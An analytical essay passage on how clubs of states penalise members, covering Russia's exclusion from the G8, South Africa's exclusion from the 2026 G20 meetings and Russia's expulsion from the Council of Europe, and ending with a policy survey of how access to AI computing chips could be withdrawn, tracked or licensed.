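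Russia's position hardened over the same period. In June 2014 the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said that the format did not exist for now but that Russia was open to signals from its partners (Interfax's *Russia not discussing return to G8* (2014)). In January 2017 he said that nobody in Moscow was discussing a return and that Russia's priority was the G20, a larger group that includes China, India and Brazil. Batchelor (2017), in *Russia announces plan to permanently leave G8 group of industrialised nations*, treats this as a decision to leave for good, but cites only remarks by Peskov and by the prime minister, Dmitry Medvedev, who said that without other major economies the G7 meant "nothing". Russia gave no formal notice of withdrawal, and the G8 had no office that could have received it.

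### Exclusion and sanctions

Western governments imposed sanctions on Russia in the same weeks, and the Hague Declaration deals with these separately from the exclusion. Its third paragraph refers to sanctions already in force against Russia and the people and entities responsible, and threatens measures against whole sectors of the economy. The United States and the EU imposed such measures in July, restricting lending to Russian state banks and sales of oil technology. The price of oil then roughly halved by the end of the year.

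Almost all the economic damage must have come from the sanctions, the oil price and the war, since cancelling a summit doesn't stop banks from lending. Exclusion might have added to investors' alarm, but the annexation had already alarmed them. Russia's exclusion has not changed since March 2014, while the sanctions have grown, so it is a poor explanation for later changes in Russia's economy.

Exclusion and sanctions together did not persuade Russia to give up Crimea, so exclusion alone would have been very unlikely to do so. In the inequality, the penalty was certain once the seven had acted, but L was very small compared with C.

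### Did it cost Russia anything?

Lavrov said in The Hague that he saw "no great tragedy" if the G8 did not meet (Hürriyet Daily News' *No 'great tragedy' if Russia expelled from G8*). Russia's government would probably have said this whether or not it minded. President Donald Trump claims that Putin "was very offended", but Trump uses this to argue that the exclusion was a mistake, so he is not a neutral witness either.

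Russia's conduct is better evidence. It lost the chance to host the world's richest democracies in Sochi, only months after holding the Winter Olympics there, which must have been embarrassing. Yet it made no visible concession to get back in. In December 2025 Putin said that he was "not interested" in returning and had in the past "essentially stopped attending" (NV's *Putin shrugs off G7 return* (2025)). He was exaggerating, since he missed the 2012 summit but attended the next one, in Northern Ireland, which was the G8's last. His other argument, that the G7's share of the world economy has shrunk, is stronger, because it makes a seat worth less than it was in 1998. The Russian analyst Fyodor Lukyanov, in an article translated by MEMRI, called the offer of a revived G8 "meaningless" as an instrument of pressure, since nobody knew what role Russia would play in it. Russia seems to have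 lost some prestige by being excluded, but far less than Crimea was worth to its government.

### Unity and the lost channel

Excluding Russia made it easier for the G7 members to express their agreement but did not create it, because they had always been free to meet without Russia. Supporters of the exclusion can still argue that it made the group more united, since the seven could now condemn Russia in summit statements without negotiating the wording with it. The seven could also discuss energy security without a major gas supplier present, and in The Hague they arranged a meeting of energy ministers to do so.

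The remaining members also became divided over Russia itself. When Alfano suggested in January 2017 that leaders should consider inviting Russia back, a German government spokesman saw no reason "to start speculating about that" (Business Recorder). From 2018 the disagreement involved the United States, the group's most powerful member.

A more serious criticism is that the exclusion closed a useful channel to Russia. Trump said in November 2026 that there might have been no war in Ukraine if Russia had remained in the G8. Russia's record as a member counts heavily against this. It was in the G8 when it invaded Georgia in 2008, and it was chairing the group when it seized Crimea. Leaders also had other ways to talk to Putin. Gândul's *Trump confirmă participarea Rusiei la summitul G20 de la Miami* (2026) reports that Trump met him in China that same month, at a summit of Asia-Pacific economies.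 The exclusion did end a small yearly meeting between Russia's president and all seven leaders. That meeting might have helped with problems where their interests overlapped, such as arms control, but there is no good way to check.

### How one leader can reopen the decision

Trump first called publicly for Russia's return on 8 June 2018, as he left for a G7 summit in Canada. Kirton (2018), in *Russia's Return to the G7/G8?*, quotes him as saying "we have a world to run", though he conceded that the decision was "up to them", meaning the other leaders. He repeated the call in later years, often blaming President Barack Obama for the exclusion, although all seven leaders had adopted the Hague Declaration.

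The American draft plan of November 2025 for ending the war in Ukraine included an invitation for Russia to rejoin the G8, Kommersant reports, and would have left Crimea in Russian hands. Western leaders publicly rejected Russia's return to the group. European officials nevertheless made a similar offer in their counter-proposal, according to an account of Reuters reporting reposted by Kuruc.info, a far-right Hungarian site. If that is accurate, even governments that opposed Russia's return regarded the seat as something they could trade in negotiations.

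On 27 November 2025 Putin said he could not imagine attending the group's meetings under current conditions, and that nobody had made Russia an offer (Vedomosti (2026)). A week later he ruled out a return. Trump raised the subject again in June and November 2026, but by early December the G7 was still meeting without Russia.

Trump can reopen the question of Russia's membership at any time because the G7 never adopted a rule for closing it, but he cannot restore the G8 alone. The other six members could refuse to attend, just as all seven refused to go to Sochi. The United States could instead focus on another group. Kommersant cites a Politico report from December 2025 that American officials were discussing a five-member forum that might include China and Russia.

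Repeated offers of readmission weaken whatever leverage the exclusion still provides. Suppose an excluded government values a seat at 20, and meeting the conditions for return means giving up something it values at 15. If complying is the only way back, it complies. If it sees a 40 per cent chance that a friendly leader will get it readmitted anyway, complying adds only 0.6 × 20 = 12 to its expected benefit, which is less than the 15 it would give up, so it waits.

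### The G20: Russia stays, South Africa is left out

The G20 has 19 member states, plus the EU and the African Union, and like the G7 it has no founding treaty. In March 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, President Joe Biden said that Russia should be removed from the G20. Indonesia, the host that year, invited Russia anyway, and Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, went to the summit in Bali. The G7 countries could not exclude Russia as they had in 2014. China, India, Brazil and other members were willing to meet with Russia, so a G7 boycott would mostly have excluded the G7 countries themselves.

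The United States, the G20 host in 2026, excluded South Africa from that year's ministerial meetings and the leaders' summit, due in Miami on 14 and 15 December. The Trump administration had boycotted the Johannesburg summit of November 2025 over what The National's *IMF, World Bank, UN and others not invited to G20 summit* (2026) calls "discredited claims" that South Africa persecutes its white Afrikaner minority. Trump also accused South Africa of failing to hand over the group's presidency properly.

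| Case | Who decided | What the state lost | What would end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia in the G8, 2014 | The seven other members | Its summit and its place in the group | The seven agreeing to meet with Russia again |
| Russia in the G20, 2022 | The host, which invited it | Nothing formal | Not applicable |
| South Africa in the G20, 2026 | The host alone | A year of meetings | A new host |

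Engineering News' *Poland to join US-hosted G20 Summit as South Africa is shunned* explains that a G20 host largely sets the agenda and has wide latitude to invite extra guests. The Trump administration used this control over invitations to exclude a member, South Africa. Anil Sooklal, a South African envoy, objected that no one country has the right to "unilaterally change the makeup of the G20" (NewKerala's *South Africa Envoy Criticizes US Over G20 Exclusion* (2026)). The American list for Miami has 19 states only because Poland, which is not a member, has taken South Africa's place (Mereja's *AU G20 seat* (2026)).

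The contrast with Russia is awkward for Washington. In April a senior American official told AFP that the United States would invite Russia because it is a G20 member, but so is South Africa. In October Lavrov attended a meeting of G20 foreign ministers in the United States, where the organisers dropped the group photograph after European officials objected to his presence. On 2 December Trump said that Russia would be represented in Miami, though he did not know whether Putin would come.

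Other members protested on South Africa's behalf but did not boycott the meetings. The head of the African Union's Commission condemned the exclusion, and in October Germany's chancellor, Friedrich Merz, called for South Africa to be invited. President Cyril Ramaphosa had not asked anyone to boycott, saying that every country must make its own decision (Modern Ghana's *South Africa prepared to 'take a break' from G20 after US ban* (2025)). His spokesman called the year "a commercial break". By late October South Africa was already working with Britain, the next host, according to Daily Maverick's *SA Has Moved On From Trump's G20 Summit Snub* (2026).

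A host can therefore almost always impose this penalty, and for almost any reason, but the penalty is small and will normally lapse when the next host takes over. A government that only has to wait a year has little reason to change its policies. Members of an informal group could prevent such exclusions by agreeing that the host must invite every member unless, say, two thirds of the others object. This rule would be similar to a breach clause and would make the group somewhat more like a treaty body such as the Council of Europe, which expelled Russia in 2022.

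## From suspension to expulsion: Russia in the Council of Europe

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation, separate from the EU, that had 47 members in 2014. Russia paid about a tenth of its ordinary budget, and membership gave people in Russia access to an international court. By acting against Russia, the Council risked losing that income and ending that access. When the G7 stopped meeting with Russia in 2014, it lost no income and nobody in Russia lost a legal right. The Council twice took away some of Russia's rights as a member and twice restored them. It then expelled Russia in March 2022, three weeks after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

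### Two bodies and a court

The Statute of the Council of Europe (1949) set up two bodies, and both can act against a member. In the Committee of Ministers, each government has one vote, cast by its foreign minister or a deputy. The Parliamentary Assembly consists of delegations from national parliaments.

The Assembly checks each delegation's credentials at the start of its yearly session, and members can challenge them. *Strengthening the decision-making process of the Parliamentary Assembly concerning credentials and voting* (De Sutter, 2019) lists three outcomes of a challenge: the Assembly can accept the delegation, reject it, or accept it but remove some of its rights. None of these affects the state's membership or its seat on the Committee of Ministers.

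Only the Committee of Ministers can expel a member. Article 3 of the Statute requires members to respect human rights and the rule of law and to cooperate sincerely. If a member seriously violates these duties, Article 8 allows the Committee to suspend its representation and ask it to withdraw. If the member refuses, the Committee can end its membership. Under Article 9, the Committee can also suspend a member that has not paid its dues, and in 1994 ministers agreed to do this after two years of non-payment except in special circumstances. Article 7 lets any member leave at the end of the year if it gives notice by the end of September, or at the end of the following year if it gives notice later.

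Article 8 does not state what majority it requires, and the Statute does not stop an accused member from voting. When ministers considered suspending Greece in the 1960s, they borrowed the two-thirds majority required to admit new members, according to an account cited in *Suspension and Expulsion of Members of the Council of Europe* (Dzehtsiarou and Coffey, 2019). With 47 members, that majority is 32 votes, so an accused government needs 15 allies to block a decision. Under the EU's Article 7, one ally is enough to block a finding of serious breach.

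Besides its vote and delegation, each member has a judge on the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg. Anyone under a member's jurisdiction, citizen or not, can complain to the Court that the state has violated the European Convention on Human Rights. The Court can award compensation. The Committee of Ministers then checks that the state has paid, put right the victim's situation and made any changes needed to stop the violation from happening again.

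### From admission to boycott

Russia joined in 1996, while its army was fighting separatists in Chechnya. Many people thought it was not ready. David Atkinson, a British member of the Assembly, argued that the Council could always suspend Russia if it failed to meet its obligations. Dzehtsiarou and Coffey point out that this is much harder once a state is a member.

In 2000 the Assembly suspended Russia's voting rights because of the second Chechen war. It restored them the next year while the fighting continued, citing Russia's apparent willingness to seek a solution that respected the Council's standards.

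The Assembly suspended Russia's voting rights again on 10 April 2014, three weeks after the annexation of Crimea. RFE/RL reported that the Assembly also barred Russia from its leading bodies and from election monitoring until the end of that year's session. In January 2015 the Assembly accepted the Russian delegation's credentials to "foster dialogue" but again denied it a vote. Mamul.am's *Citing Ukraine, PACE renews sanctions against Russian delegation* says that the Assembly would consider restoring the delegation's rights if Russia made "marked and measurable progress" on the Assembly's demands, including withdrawal from Crimea.

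Sergei Naryshkin, a senior Russian parliamentarian, had warned that Russia would stop taking part if it lost its rights again, according to The Moscow Times' *PACE Votes to Deprive Russia of Voting Rights, Again* (2015). From 2016 the Russian parliament sent no credentials to the Assembly, apparently to avoid the embarrassment of a rejection. During this boycott, Russia's government kept its full vote in the Committee of Ministers, which had not used Article 8.

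### Leverage in reverse, 2017 to 2019

On 30 June 2017 Lavrov told the Council's secretary general, Thorbjørn Jagland, that Russia was suspending its payments. Agence Europe's *Russia announces that it is suspending its contribution to the budget* says Lavrov wanted the Assembly to restore the delegation's rights fully and unconditionally. Russia had paid €10.8 million of the €33 million it owed for that year, according to the Council of Europe's *Unpaid contributions* (2017). It paid nothing for 2018. By this time Russia was staying away from the Assembly by choice, although it had good reason to expect new restrictions if it returned.

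Jagland told the Assembly in October 2017 that without Russia's dues the Council would have to cut its staff by 10 per cent (Panorama.am's *Secretary General* (2017)). By 2019 he had prepared budget cuts of €32.4 million and a departure scheme for 250 employees. The Council of Europe reports that he saw no other source of funds, saying that the EU was not a "rich uncle" and that no bank would lend an unknown sum for an unknown period.

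Divided equally among the other 46 governments, however, €33 million a year came to only about €720,000 each. The European Stability Initiative, a think tank, accused Russia of blackmail and urged the other members to cover the gap, but they didn't (European Stability Initiative's *Berlin*). Two governments had even blocked a budget that merely kept up with inflation, although a two-thirds majority was enough to pass it. In *Budget and priorities of the Council of Europe for the biennium 2020-2021* (2019), the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe expressed surprise that the others didn't outvote them. Russia's leverage came more from the other members' reluctance to replace its contribution than from the size of that contribution.

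The Council could penalise a late payer by charging interest or, more harshly, by suspending it. Interest accrued without a vote, at 0.5 per cent a month for six months and 1 per cent a month after that. Suspension under the two-year rule would have applied to Russia from the middle of 2019. In October 2018 Jagland warned that Russia might have to leave the Council over its dues, and appealed to governments to prevent "Ruxit" (Interfax's *CoE secretary general*). The two-year rule, which ministers had adopted to put pressure on debtors, now also put pressure on the ministers, because enforcing it might drive Russia out.

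The inequality from the first section also applied to the Council, which had to decide whether to comply with Russia's demand. Suppose the other members valued the Assembly's power to suspend voting rights at 25. If they refused to give it up, they would lose 10 through unpaid dues and disruption, and would face a one-in-two chance of losing Russia altogether, which they valued at 40. Their expected loss would be 10 + 0.5 × 40 = 30, which is more than 25, so they would give in. If they had agreed in advance to share any shortfall, and this had reduced the 10 to 3, their expected loss would have been 23 and they would have held out. A club that depends on members' dues should therefore set up a reserve or a rule for sharing shortfalls before it needs one. The Assembly had repeatedly asked for a reserve.

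### The vote of June 2019

A first attempt at a compromise, which would have required a two-thirds majority to sanction a delegation, failed in October 2018. Panorama.am's *PACE refers controversial draft resolution over Russia back to committee* (2018) reports that the Assembly sent the draft back to committee by 99 votes to 79. In May 2019 the Committee of Ministers, meeting in Helsinki, declared that all members were entitled to take part equally in both bodies unless Article 7, 8 or 9 applied. It also said it would welcome every delegation at the Assembly's June session, which was to elect a new secretary general.

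The Assembly then changed its rules so that it could no longer suspend a delegation's rights to vote, speak or be represented when someone challenged the delegation's credentials. It passed the change by 118 votes to 62, with 10 abstentions, after a debate that ran past midnight on 24 June. *Strengthening the decision-making process of the Parliamentary Assembly concerning credentials and voting* (Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, 2019) contains the change and also invites absent parliaments to send delegations at once. Later the same day, the Assembly complained in its opinion on the budget that a member state had "taken hostage" the organisation.

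About a week later, Russia paid its €33 million for 2019 (Agence Europe, *Russia resumes payments*, 2019). By early September the Council had received 97 per cent of the €54.7 million due for 2017 and 2018, its spokesman told TASS. Russia still owed about €8.8 million in interest, according to the Council of Europe's *Unpaid contributions and interest on late payments* (2019). Russia had regained its rights without leaving Crimea, another case in which a state returned without reforming.

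Supporters of the change had a reasonable constitutional argument. In his annual report that April, Jagland said that decisions to remove a delegation's vote belonged to the Committee of Ministers (UNIAN). The existing arrangement let parliamentarians punish a state while their own governments kept working with it. Russia's absence from the Assembly also affected the Court, because the Assembly elects the Court's judges. The speaker of Russia's upper house had claimed that judges elected without Russia could not give valid judgments against it. Dzehtsiarou and Coffey reject this claim because the Convention does not require every delegation to vote, but Russia's return meant it could no longer make the claim about judges elected afterwards.

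Opponents replied that the Committee had no authority to tell the Assembly how to run itself, since the Statute lets the Assembly adopt its own rules (Strasbourg Observers, 2019). This objection is stronger against the Committee's pressure than against the rule change, because the Assembly did vote for the change. In *PACE resolution to lift sanctions on Russia “strategic defeat”*, the law professor Waelbroeck mainly blamed France and Germany for the push to readmit Russia and called the resolution's harmless-sounding title misleading. Ukraine said the vote sent a "very bad message" to Moscow (Banks, 2019, *Russian voting rights restored by CoE despite Crimea annexation*).

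The opponents were right that the Assembly had set a precedent by showing that a large contributor could get a rule changed by refusing to pay. The Assembly had also given up its milder penalty, apparently keeping only the option of rejecting a whole delegation, and left other sanctions to a Committee that had never used Article 8. But if Russia had left in 2019, people there would have lost access to the Court about three years earlier, and the Court would have had no authority over what Russian forces did in Ukraine in 2022.

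### Twenty days in 2022

Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, and the Committee suspended Russia's representation in both bodies the next day. The Council called this "not a final measure but a temporary one" (The Moscow Times (2022)). According to Wikipedia's *Russia in the Council of Europe*, 42 of the 47 members voted for suspension, ten more than the required two-thirds majority.

On 15 March Russia gave notice that it was leaving. The same day, the Assembly unanimously adopted an opinion that Russia could no longer be a member. On 16 March the Committee ended Russia's membership with immediate effect (Council of Europe's *Resolution CM/Res(2022)2 on the cessation of the membership of the Russian Federation* (2022)), the first expulsion in the Council's history.

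| Measure | Who decided | What Russia lost | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of Assembly rights, 2014 and 2015 | Assembly | Its vote and its places on leading bodies | Its delegation and its seat on the Committee |
| Suspension, 25 February 2022 | Committee of Ministers | Representation in both bodies | Membership, dues, its judge and the Convention |
| Expulsion, 16 March 2022 | Committee of Ministers | Membership | The Convention for six months, debts and the duty to carry out judgments |

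The suspension took rights away from Russia's government but not from people in Russia. The Council of Europe's *Resolution CM/Res(2022)1 on legal and financial consequences of the suspension* (2022) confirms that the Court would go on hearing cases against Russia and that Russia still had to pay its dues. Clubs that provide services to individuals could use the same approach.

In *The Question of Expelling Recalcitrant Member States* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2022), law professor Konstantinos Magliveras criticises the procedure used to expel Russia. The Committee never formally asked Russia to withdraw, although Article 8 provides for this step before expulsion. It did not give Russia a hearing, and the Statute provides no appeal. Magliveras is right that these omissions are awkward for an organisation devoted to the rule of law. A hearing would hardly have changed the outcome, since nobody disputed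 that Russian troops were in Ukraine, but it could matter a great deal in a less obvious case. The Committee could give accused members a right of reply with a short deadline, without years of hearings like those under the EU's Article 7.

Russia's withdrawal would have taken effect only on 31 December 2022. Expulsion removed it nine and a half months earlier and prevented it from presenting its departure as entirely its own decision. The Council also lost money, because Russia owed dues for 2022 only up to 16 March, about a fifth of the year.

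### How Greece left

The Council had come close to expelling a member once before. After army officers seized power in Greece in 1967, Denmark, Norway, Sweden and the Netherlands brought a case against Greece under the Convention. The European Commission of Human Rights, which then examined cases before the Court did, found that Greece had systematically violated the Convention. Some in the Council wanted to expel Greece, hoping it would help restore democracy, but others thought expulsion would cost the Council all its influence over the officers.

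Greece announced its withdrawal in December 1969, before ministers could vote on its suspension. Because it gave notice after September, its membership formally lasted until 31 December 1970. It rejoined in November 1974, four months after the military government collapsed. Exclusion may have isolated the officers, but the immediate cause of their fall was a disaster in Cyprus, where they had backed a coup and Turkey had responded by invading.

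Greece in 1969 and Russia in 2022 both resigned when they could see that they were about to lose a vote. The ministers let Greece's resignation settle the matter, but they expelled Russia anyway. Expelling a member that has resigned puts the other members' judgement on record, and a club can make this easier by stating in its rules that a resignation does not stop proceedings already under way.

Greece's return does not suggest that Russia will also return. The Greek officers lost power after seven years, and the democratic government that replaced them wanted to rejoin. Russia's government was still in power and at war in late 2026.

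### What expulsion changed for individuals

Russia ceased to be a party to the Convention on 16 September 2022, six months after its expulsion. The Court can still hear complaints about anything Russia did before that date (European Court of Human Rights, *The Russian Federation ceases to be a Party to the European Convention*, 2022). More than 17,000 applications against Russia were pending at the time. The Court cannot hear complaints about later acts, such as torture by the Russian police.

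Expulsion may not have caused all of this loss. Russia had also announced that it intended to denounce the Convention, which requires six months' notice. If it had given formal notice on 15 March, the Convention would have stopped applying to it at almost the same time as it did after expulsion. If it had left the Council without denouncing the Convention, people in Russia would have kept their access to the Court until the end of the year.

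The Court has continued to rule on earlier events. In July 2025 it found Russia responsible for widespread abuses in Ukraine and for shooting down Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 in 2014. The judgment covers almost seven months of the full-scale invasion because the Convention bound Russia until September 2022.

The Court cannot make Russia pay, however. The Council of Europe's *Resolution CM/Res(2022)3 on legal and financial consequences of the cessation of membership* (2022) states that Russia must still carry out judgments on acts committed before the cut-off, and that it may attend the Committee's meetings supervising those judgments but not vote. But in June 2022 Russia adopted a law under which its authorities would not carry out judgments that took effect after 15 March. Victims can still get an official finding that Russia wronged them, but they are unlikely to receive any money.

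Membership had not guaranteed payment either. In 2014 the Court ordered Russia to pay almost €2 billion, more than fifty times its yearly dues, to former shareholders of Yukos, an oil company that the state had broken up. Russia's Constitutional Court ruled in 2017 that the country could not carry out the judgment. Dzehtsiarou and Coffey reported in 2019 that the Committee had closed only 743 of 2,492 Russian cases, which it does once a state has done everything the judgment requires.

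### Should a club keep a violator inside?

Jagland said Russia's departure would be "very, very bad" because the Court mattered so much to Russian citizens. This was the main argument for keeping Russia in, and many Russian human rights activists agreed. The Court was useful mostly in cases that did not threaten the government, such as those over unpaid pensions or poor prison conditions, but these cases made a real difference to the people who brought them. The main alternative, the UN Human Rights Committee, also hears individual complaints, but its decisions are not legally binding.

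Dzehtsiarou and Coffey, writing three years before the expulsion, accepted that some people would lose protection if Russia was expelled, but argued that this could not justify a state's membership forever if the Council could not improve that state's conduct overall. Membership was supposed to make Russia more democratic, and after more than twenty years the opposite had happened. The Council's tolerance also damaged its credibility with other members. A member of Azerbaijan's parliament had already proposed a law modelled on the one that let Russia's Constitutional Court reject Strasbourg judgments.

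They also doubted two practical objections to expulsion. One was that other members would follow Russia out, but the Council had survived Greece's departure. The other was the loss of Russia's dues, about 11 per cent of the ordinary budget. But 12.2 per cent of the cases pending before the Court in 2017 were against Russia, so its departure would eventually reduce the Court's work too. The comparison is rough because the Court accounts for only part of the Council's spending, and thousands of cases against Russia remained after its dues stopped.

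A club that loses a member may also become more reluctant to punish others. After South Africa left the International Labour Organisation in the 1960s under threat of expulsion, the organisation largely ignored Portugal's conduct in its African colonies. Dzehtsiarou and Coffey cite this as a warning that members may go easier on the next offender to avoid another departure.

Before 2022, the case for keeping Russia in was stronger, but not on the 2019 terms. The Council could have covered the missing dues, kept the Assembly's sanctions and left the Court open to people in Russia. Russia might then have left, but that would have been its own decision. After the full-scale invasion, a long suspension would have protected individuals better than expulsion if Russia had agreed to stay. Once Russia gave notice of withdrawal on 15 March, the Committee could decide only how and when Russia left.

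## What computing access can be withdrawn, and how quickly

A supplier of computing can cut off access without the other side's cooperation, at least if the machines are in a place it controls. The Council of Europe, by contrast, could not make Russia carry out the judgments against it after expelling it. Compute, the processing power developers use to train and run AI models, comes mostly from specialised chips, and the American company Nvidia designs many of the most advanced ones. A coalition could give its members compute by letting them use a model that runs elsewhere, renting them computing power, selling them chips to install at home, or promising further deliveries and servicing. A supplier can stop some of these within minutes but can hardly take back others at all.

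### Four kinds of access

| Benefit | Who can stop it | How fast | What the member keeps | Ways round a cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use of a hosted model | The developer or the cloud company that runs it | Minutes | Past answers, and any model trained on them | Accounts in another name, other models |
| Rented computing | The cloud company, or a government that regulates it | Minutes, or months under a new law | Data and models it has copied out | Front companies, several small providers |
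| Chips in the member's territory | Nobody by remote control, as far as is publicly known | Only by seizure or voluntary return | The chips | None needed |
| Future deliveries and servicing | The chipmaker or its government | From the next shipment | Everything already installed | Smuggling, other suppliers |

A hosted model runs on machines that its developer or a cloud company controls, and customers use it over the internet. Cloud companies already suspend accounts routinely, according to Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). A member that loses access keeps the answers it has received and may have used them to train a smaller model of its own, a technique called distillation. It can also try to sign up again under another company's name, which may work if the developer doesn't check who its customers are.

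With rented computing, the customer runs its own programs on the cloud company's chips. The company can stop those programs just as quickly, but only while it controls the building. If the data centre is in the member's territory, the government there could seize it and keep the machines running.

Access may also be withdrawn more slowly by law than by technical means. In November 2026 the US Department of Commerce extended its export controls to rented computing. A data centre anywhere may now need a licence to give companies based in China, or in certain other countries, large amounts of computing power from chips under US control, even chips it installed earlier, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The threshold is equivalent to about 750 Nvidia H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US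 AI Chips Abroad* (2026), which cites TechCrunch. Providers already above it have 90 days to get a licence, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). Their customers therefore have up to 90 days to finish training runs and copy their data.

Customers can evade such a rule by splitting their work across several providers, so that none sees the whole. Ansari cites a calculation by RAND, an American research institute, that a developer could in theory have hidden the training of the language model BLOOM by splitting it into 58 smaller jobs. The US rule covers linked data centres and, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), also takes into account the customer's ultimate parent company. This helps only if the provider can identify the parent.

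Chips that a member has bought and installed are the hardest to take back. A supplier can stop updating their software or replacing failed units, but withholding replacements would do little damage. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) cites a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing centre, in which about 0.45 per cent needed replacing each year. At that rate, a member with 10,000 chips would lose about 45 a year and still have almost 98 per cent of them after five years. Older chips may fail more often, and a cooling system may break before the chips do. Even so, few governments would change an important policy just to get spare parts.

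Stopping future chip deliveries is the hardware penalty governments use most. It needs no special technology, because an official only has to refuse an export licence. But the member keeps its existing chips and can try to buy more through smugglers.

### How chips are smuggled

A typical smuggling scheme starts with a legal import. In Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, Erich Grunewald says that a shell company or distributor in a third country, such as Malaysia, imports the chips, relabels them and ships them to China. The shell company then disappears. Some shipments contain a handful of chips and others as many as 10,000. The article also cites a Financial Times investigation that found $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips had reached China in three months.

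The trade has continued despite years of controls. In September 2026, C4ADS (2026), which investigates illicit networks, mapped active routes through universities and Southeast Asia. It also examined the ownership of a $4.6 billion chip importer already under US scrutiny.

Inspections don't always catch smugglers. In 2026, US prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to Avellar and Grunewald, the indictment alleges that the men replaced the missing servers with non-working copies carrying genuine-looking labels and serial numbers. One of the men allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection.

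Chips should be easier to trace than the diamonds smuggled through Cameroon, because so few companies can make them. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, note that TSMC of Taiwan makes almost all of the most advanced processors, and that only three companies make the special memory they need. They conclude that an international agreement could track every new AI chip from the factory onwards.

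Chips that buyers already have would be harder to find. The research institute Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that owned them. The remaining 4.5 million include 1.1 million attributed to China, as well as chips held by small or unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites reliably spot data centres that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, but might miss smaller ones. A small member could perhaps meet much of its need with smuggled chips in a data centre below that size. A large member that wanted to train leading models would need far more chips, which would be harder to hide.

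### Reaching chips after delivery

Engineers and policy researchers have proposed several ways for a supplier to keep some control over chips it has sold. The assessments below of how ready each method is draw mainly on Ansari's April 2026 ratings and later announcements by Nvidia.

| Means | What it does | State of development in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| On-site inspection | Confirms that the chips are where the buyer says | In use |
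| Chip registry | Records each chip's owner and location | Feasible soon |
| Location check | Estimates a chip's position from how fast it replies | Early versions in use |
| Expiring licence | Slows or stops a chip unless somebody renews its permission | Some parts exist, but a secure version needs research |
| Embedded off-switch | Blocks essential functions throughout the chip | Design only |
| Hardware guarantee | Enforces agreed rules through a second processor in a sealed case | Proposal only |

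A registry would list every advanced chip by serial number. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that US officials could then pick chips at random and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send them to a nearby embassy. An owner who had sold the chips abroad would struggle to get them back in time. But the registry would depend on honest reports from resellers, and some foreign governments may not help collect them.

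Location checks work because no signal travels faster than light. A server at a known place sends the chip a message, and the chip replies with a code that proves its identity. Light covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if a server in Singapore gets the reply within 5 milliseconds, the chip must be within 750 kilometres. Hong Kong is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a reply from there would take at least 17 milliseconds. Internet traffic is slower than light and takes indirect routes, so the test has to allow extra time. A smuggler with a fast private cable could exploit that allowance to make a chip seem closer than it is.

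Researchers have built a basic version for the H100. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the software would cost less than $1 million to develop and the servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year to run. They note that the method cannot find a chip in a warehouse or on a ship, because the chip has to be switched on and connected.

Nvidia has since gone from offering location checks to requiring them for some cloud providers. In December 2025 TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* described an optional update that customers could install themselves. On 30 November 2026 the company announced that some cloud providers outside the United States would have to use the resulting tool, Fleet Intelligence, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. The tool then covered more than 100,000 processors,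 about 0.5 per cent of the worldwide total given by Epoch AI.

In early December, Congress was still considering a wider requirement, the Chip Security Act. It would make chipmakers track their advanced processors and report suspected diversion, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements untested and potentially unworkable. But Congressman Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him they could comply. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026) adds that Nvidia never put this in writing and did not confirm it. The bill would help officials find a diverted chip but would not let them switch it off. Foster plans to propose a stricter law requiring advanced chips to verify a licence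 before connecting.

### Licences that expire

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes how such a licence could work. The supplier issues a code that unlocks a certain amount of computation. Once the chip has used this up, it shuts down or slows down until its owner gets another code. In a version that RAND examined, an unlicensed chip would run at 1 per cent of its normal performance. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) explains that the chip can check the licence by itself, so disconnecting it from the internet would not help the owner.

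An expiring licence works much like an IMF instalment, since the benefit ends unless somebody renews it. The licence's length determines how fast the penalty takes effect. If licences last 90 days and a breach is equally likely at any time, the member will have about 45 days left on average. If licences instead cover a fixed number of calculations, a member that expects not to be renewed can make them last longer by running its chips less.

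The main risk is that owners will disable the check, since they have physical possession of the chip. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes spreading thousands of small security circuits across each chip, so that an attacker would have to defeat many of them. Each circuit would stop an essential function if it did not receive a current authorisation. Ten thousand circuits would need at most 400 million transistors, about 0.5 per cent of the number in an H100. Ansari doubts that circuits this small have enough room for protection against attacks that read secret codes from a chip's power use.

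The more ambitious design in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) puts the AI chip in a sealed case with a second processor that monitors everything going in and out. The second processor could enforce an agreed limit on training, require a current licence, or block the chip unless the owner installed an update every three months or so. Opening the case would erase the chip's secret codes and could destroy the chip. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, but they expect early versions to be less secure and to support only simpler rules.

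Ansari thinks protection against tampering need not be perfect. A government laboratory could probably defeat the controls on a few chips, but altering thousands one by one would cost too much. A state could do more damage by secretly changing the design or corrupting the factory, because one flaw would then affect every chip.

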